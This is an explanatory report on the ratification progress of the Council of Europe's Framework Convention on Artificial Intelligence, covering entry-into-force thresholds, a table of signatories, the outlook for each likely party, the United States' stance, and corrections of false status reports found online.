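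The EU's ratification counts towards the five required for entry into force, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states. Bosnia and Herzegovina's counts towards both, so the Convention needs three more ratifications, at least two of them from member states. Ratification by Iceland, Norway and Japan would meet these conditions, while ratification by Canada, Israel and Japan would bring the total to five without enough member states.

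A signatory that ratifies after the treaty has entered into force must go through the same waiting period before the treaty binds it. Only the EU, the Council of Europe's members and the eleven other states that took part in the negotiations may sign now. Once the treaty is in force, the Committee of Ministers may invite other countries to join if every party agrees. Brazil, India and South Korea, for example, cannot join before it enters into force.

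### The effect of the EU joining alone

Because the EU joined without its member states, 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 members cannot count towards the threshold. The three ratifications required from Council members must come from the other 19. By October 2026, all of these except Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye had signed.

The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention had the same ratification threshold and opened for signature in November 2001. Albania, Croatia, Estonia, Hungary and Lithuania were the first five countries to ratify it, and it entered into force in July 2004, after about 31 months. Estonia, Hungary and Lithuania were about to join the EU when they ratified, and Croatia joined later. If the EU had taken over that treaty as it has the AI Convention, these four countries could not ratify it today without the EU's permission.

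The AI Convention is not yet slow by that standard. It would match the cybercrime convention's pace if it entered into force in April 2027, which is still possible in theory.

If the EU does not get 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, it plans to let its member states join the treaty. This fallback is unlikely to help the treaty enter into force, because the parties will negotiate those votes only after it has done so.

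### Who has signed

On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories (the EU and twenty states) and one ratification, the EU's. Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified five days later. Lists with only twenty signatories are out of date, because the Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 when Albania signed in June.

| Date of signature | Council of Europe members | Others | Total |
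|---|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom | EU, Israel, United States | 10 |
| 5 November 2024 | Montenegro | | 11 |
| 11 February 2025 | | Canada, Japan | 13 |
| 27 February 2025 | Liechtenstein | | 14 |
| 27 March 2025 | Switzerland | | 15 |
| 15 May 2025 | Ukraine | | 16 |
| 2 September 2025 | | Uruguay | 17 |
| 9 December 2025 | Bosnia and Herzegovina | | 18 |
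| 27 January 2026 | Armenia | | 19 |
| 8 May 2026 | North Macedonia | | 20 |
| 15 June 2026 | Albania | | 21 |

Nine states and the EU signed on the first day, and Irish Tech News lists the same ten signatories. Others have since signed one or two at a time. All four states that signed between December 2025 and June 2026 are Council of Europe members from the Balkans or the Caucasus. No state outside Europe has signed since Uruguay in September 2025.

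### Bosnia and Herzegovina's ratification

Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified the Convention less than eleven months after signing it, about half the time the EU took. Its government had prepared both steps together. In 2025 the country's Council of Ministers told the human rights ministry to sign the Convention and then send the foreign ministry the documents needed to start ratification.

The country ratified the AI Convention on the same day as Council of Europe treaties on organ trafficking and on the protection of lawyers. Handling the treaties together may have saved time. It also suggests that the government treated the AI Convention more as part of its general cooperation with the Council of Europe than as a separate project on AI.

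This ratification counts as much towards entry into force as one by the United Kingdom would. A few small countries could therefore bring the Convention into force while most countries with large AI industries remained outside it. Cepeda and Cunha hope that the treaty will spread the EU's standards. Whether it does depends more on which countries ratify than on how soon the total reaches five.

### Where the likeliest next parties stand

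Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein have a fairly easy legal route to ratification, because the AI Act is meant to apply to them through the European Economic Area. Norway opened a consultation on a draft law to implement the Act in June 2025. With such a law in place, the three countries would implement the Convention largely as the EU does, but they would still have to ratify it separately. Norway has already made one of the necessary decisions by declaring how it will treat private companies.

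Switzerland has set out the clearest timetable. In February 2025 its government, the Federal Council, announced that it would ratify the Convention and change Swiss law where necessary. It asked for a draft of these changes by the end of 2026, covering in particular transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision. The draft will then go to public consultation and to both chambers of parliament for debate. Opponents could then force a referendum by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days. Switzerland is therefore very unlikely to be among the first five to ratify.

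The United Kingdom gave no date for ratification when it signed. The government said it would work with regulators, the devolved administrations and local authorities on how to apply the treaty. Before ratifying, it must normally lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, during which either house can object. Parliament does not have to vote in favour, but the House of Commons can delay ratification repeatedly. Preparation could take much longer than the parliamentary stage, because the UK usually brings its law into line with a treaty before ratifying it.

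**Ukraine's** parliament must pass a law to ratify the Convention. When Ukraine signed, it declared that the Convention would not apply in Russian-occupied territory until Ukraine regained control there. Its government has favoured a gradual approach to AI, with voluntary tools for companies first and legislation modelled on the EU's later. The Convention's flexible rule on companies suits that approach, and Ukraine has already chosen the looser option, so it could probably ratify before it has a general AI law.

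Moldova plans to bring the AI Act into national law as part of joining the EU, according to Moldpres' *Moldova signs Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, which calls the Convention a complement to the Act. Moldova could ratify the Convention first, since the Convention does not require a law as detailed as the Act.

Seven of the fifteen member states that have signed are candidates for EU membership: Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Ukraine. Candidates are expected to bring their law closer to the EU's, which gives them a reason to join a treaty that the EU has joined, although Georgia's progress towards membership has stalled. They can ratify on their own only until they enter the EU, when they would come under its exclusive competence. Montenegro, the most advanced of them, hopes to join the EU in 2028.

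Japan and Canada matter more for the treaty's reach than for its entry into force, because together they could supply only one of the three missing ratifications. Japan's parliament must approve the treaty. The AI promotion law it passed in May 2025 relies on general principles and cooperation by companies and contains no penalties, so the government may prefer "other appropriate measures" for the private sector. Canada normally puts treaties before the House of Commons for 21 sitting days before ratifying them. A bill to regulate AI, which the government might have used to carry out the Convention, lapsed in January 2025. The provinces control many of the public services that use AI, so Canada may want to use the reservation for federal states.

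Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and the EU candidates are the most likely to provide the two ratifications still needed from Council of Europe member states. None has a large domestic AI industry to persuade, and most are adopting similar EU rules in any case.

### The United States

The United States signed the convention on 5 September 2024, under President Biden. Hoxtell's interviewees said the administration wanted like-minded democracies to agree on what governments should and should not do with AI. One described the treaty as a tool in the US rivalry with China.

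President Trump's administration has not ratified the Convention, and its actions and statements on AI suggest that it is unlikely to. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. On 11 February 2025, the day Canada and Japan signed the Convention, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation at a summit in Paris, and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. That September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to exert central control over AI.

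In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations. They included the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, but the order did not mention the AI Convention. The Dutch government's treaty database still listed the United States as a signatory in October and recorded no renunciation.

The signature obliges the United States only to refrain from defeating the treaty's object and purpose, not to assess AI risks, provide remedies or report on what it does. The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which contains this rule, but it has generally accepted the rule as customary law. Loosening federal rules on AI would hardly break that rule, because the AI Convention leaves so much to each government and the United States has not yet agreed to carry it out.

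A government can end this limited duty by announcing that it does not intend to become a party. The United States did so in 2002 for the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, and in 2019, under Trump, for the Arms Trade Treaty. It has made no such announcement about the AI Convention, possibly because the administration sees nothing to gain from a formal exit. A later president could therefore still ratify the treaty without signing it again. That president could seek the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting, or try to join by executive agreement if existing American law was enough to carry out the treaty.

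The administration's conduct therefore gives little support to Cunha's expectation that the United States would join. The Convention can enter into force without the United States, whose ratification would not count towards the three required from Council of Europe member states. But Hoxtell argues that the treaty's value depends on ratifications beyond Europe, and the most important of these would be the United States'.

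### False reports about the treaty's status

Several websites overstate the Convention's progress towards entry into force. For example, an update dated August 2025 to Werner's (2024) article *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* states that the Convention had passed the ratification threshold and would enter into force on 1 November 2025. It lists the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified.

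None of these three had ratified, and France had not signed. The treaty could have taken effect on 1 November 2025 only if the threshold had been met that July, but the first ratification came in May 2026. The November date looks credible because the treaty must take effect on the first day of a month.

Another error concerns the number of countries involved. A copy of a Wikipedia article, *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, states that more than 50 countries, including the EU's member states, "have endorsed" the Convention, which readers can easily take to mean that these countries have signed it. Only twenty states have signed, and endorsement is not a step in joining a treaty. The figure probably comes from the negotiations, in which the 46 members of the Council of Europe and eleven other states took part.

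The safest way to check such claims is to look at both the ratification and entry-into-force columns in the Treaty Office's table of signatures and ratifications. In the Dutch database, the entry-into-force column was still empty for the EU in October 2026.
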